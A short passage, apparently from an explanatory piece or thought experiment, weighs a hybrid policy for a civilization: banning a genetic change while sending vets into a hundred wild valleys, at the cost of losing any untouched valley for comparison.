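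The civilization could also combine parts of the two routes. It could ban the genetic change but still send vets into all hundred valleys within five years, ready to withdraw them if the winters went badly. That would help the animals almost as soon as the handover would. But every valley would stop being wild before most people had learned to care about what replaced it, and no untouched valley would be left for comparison.
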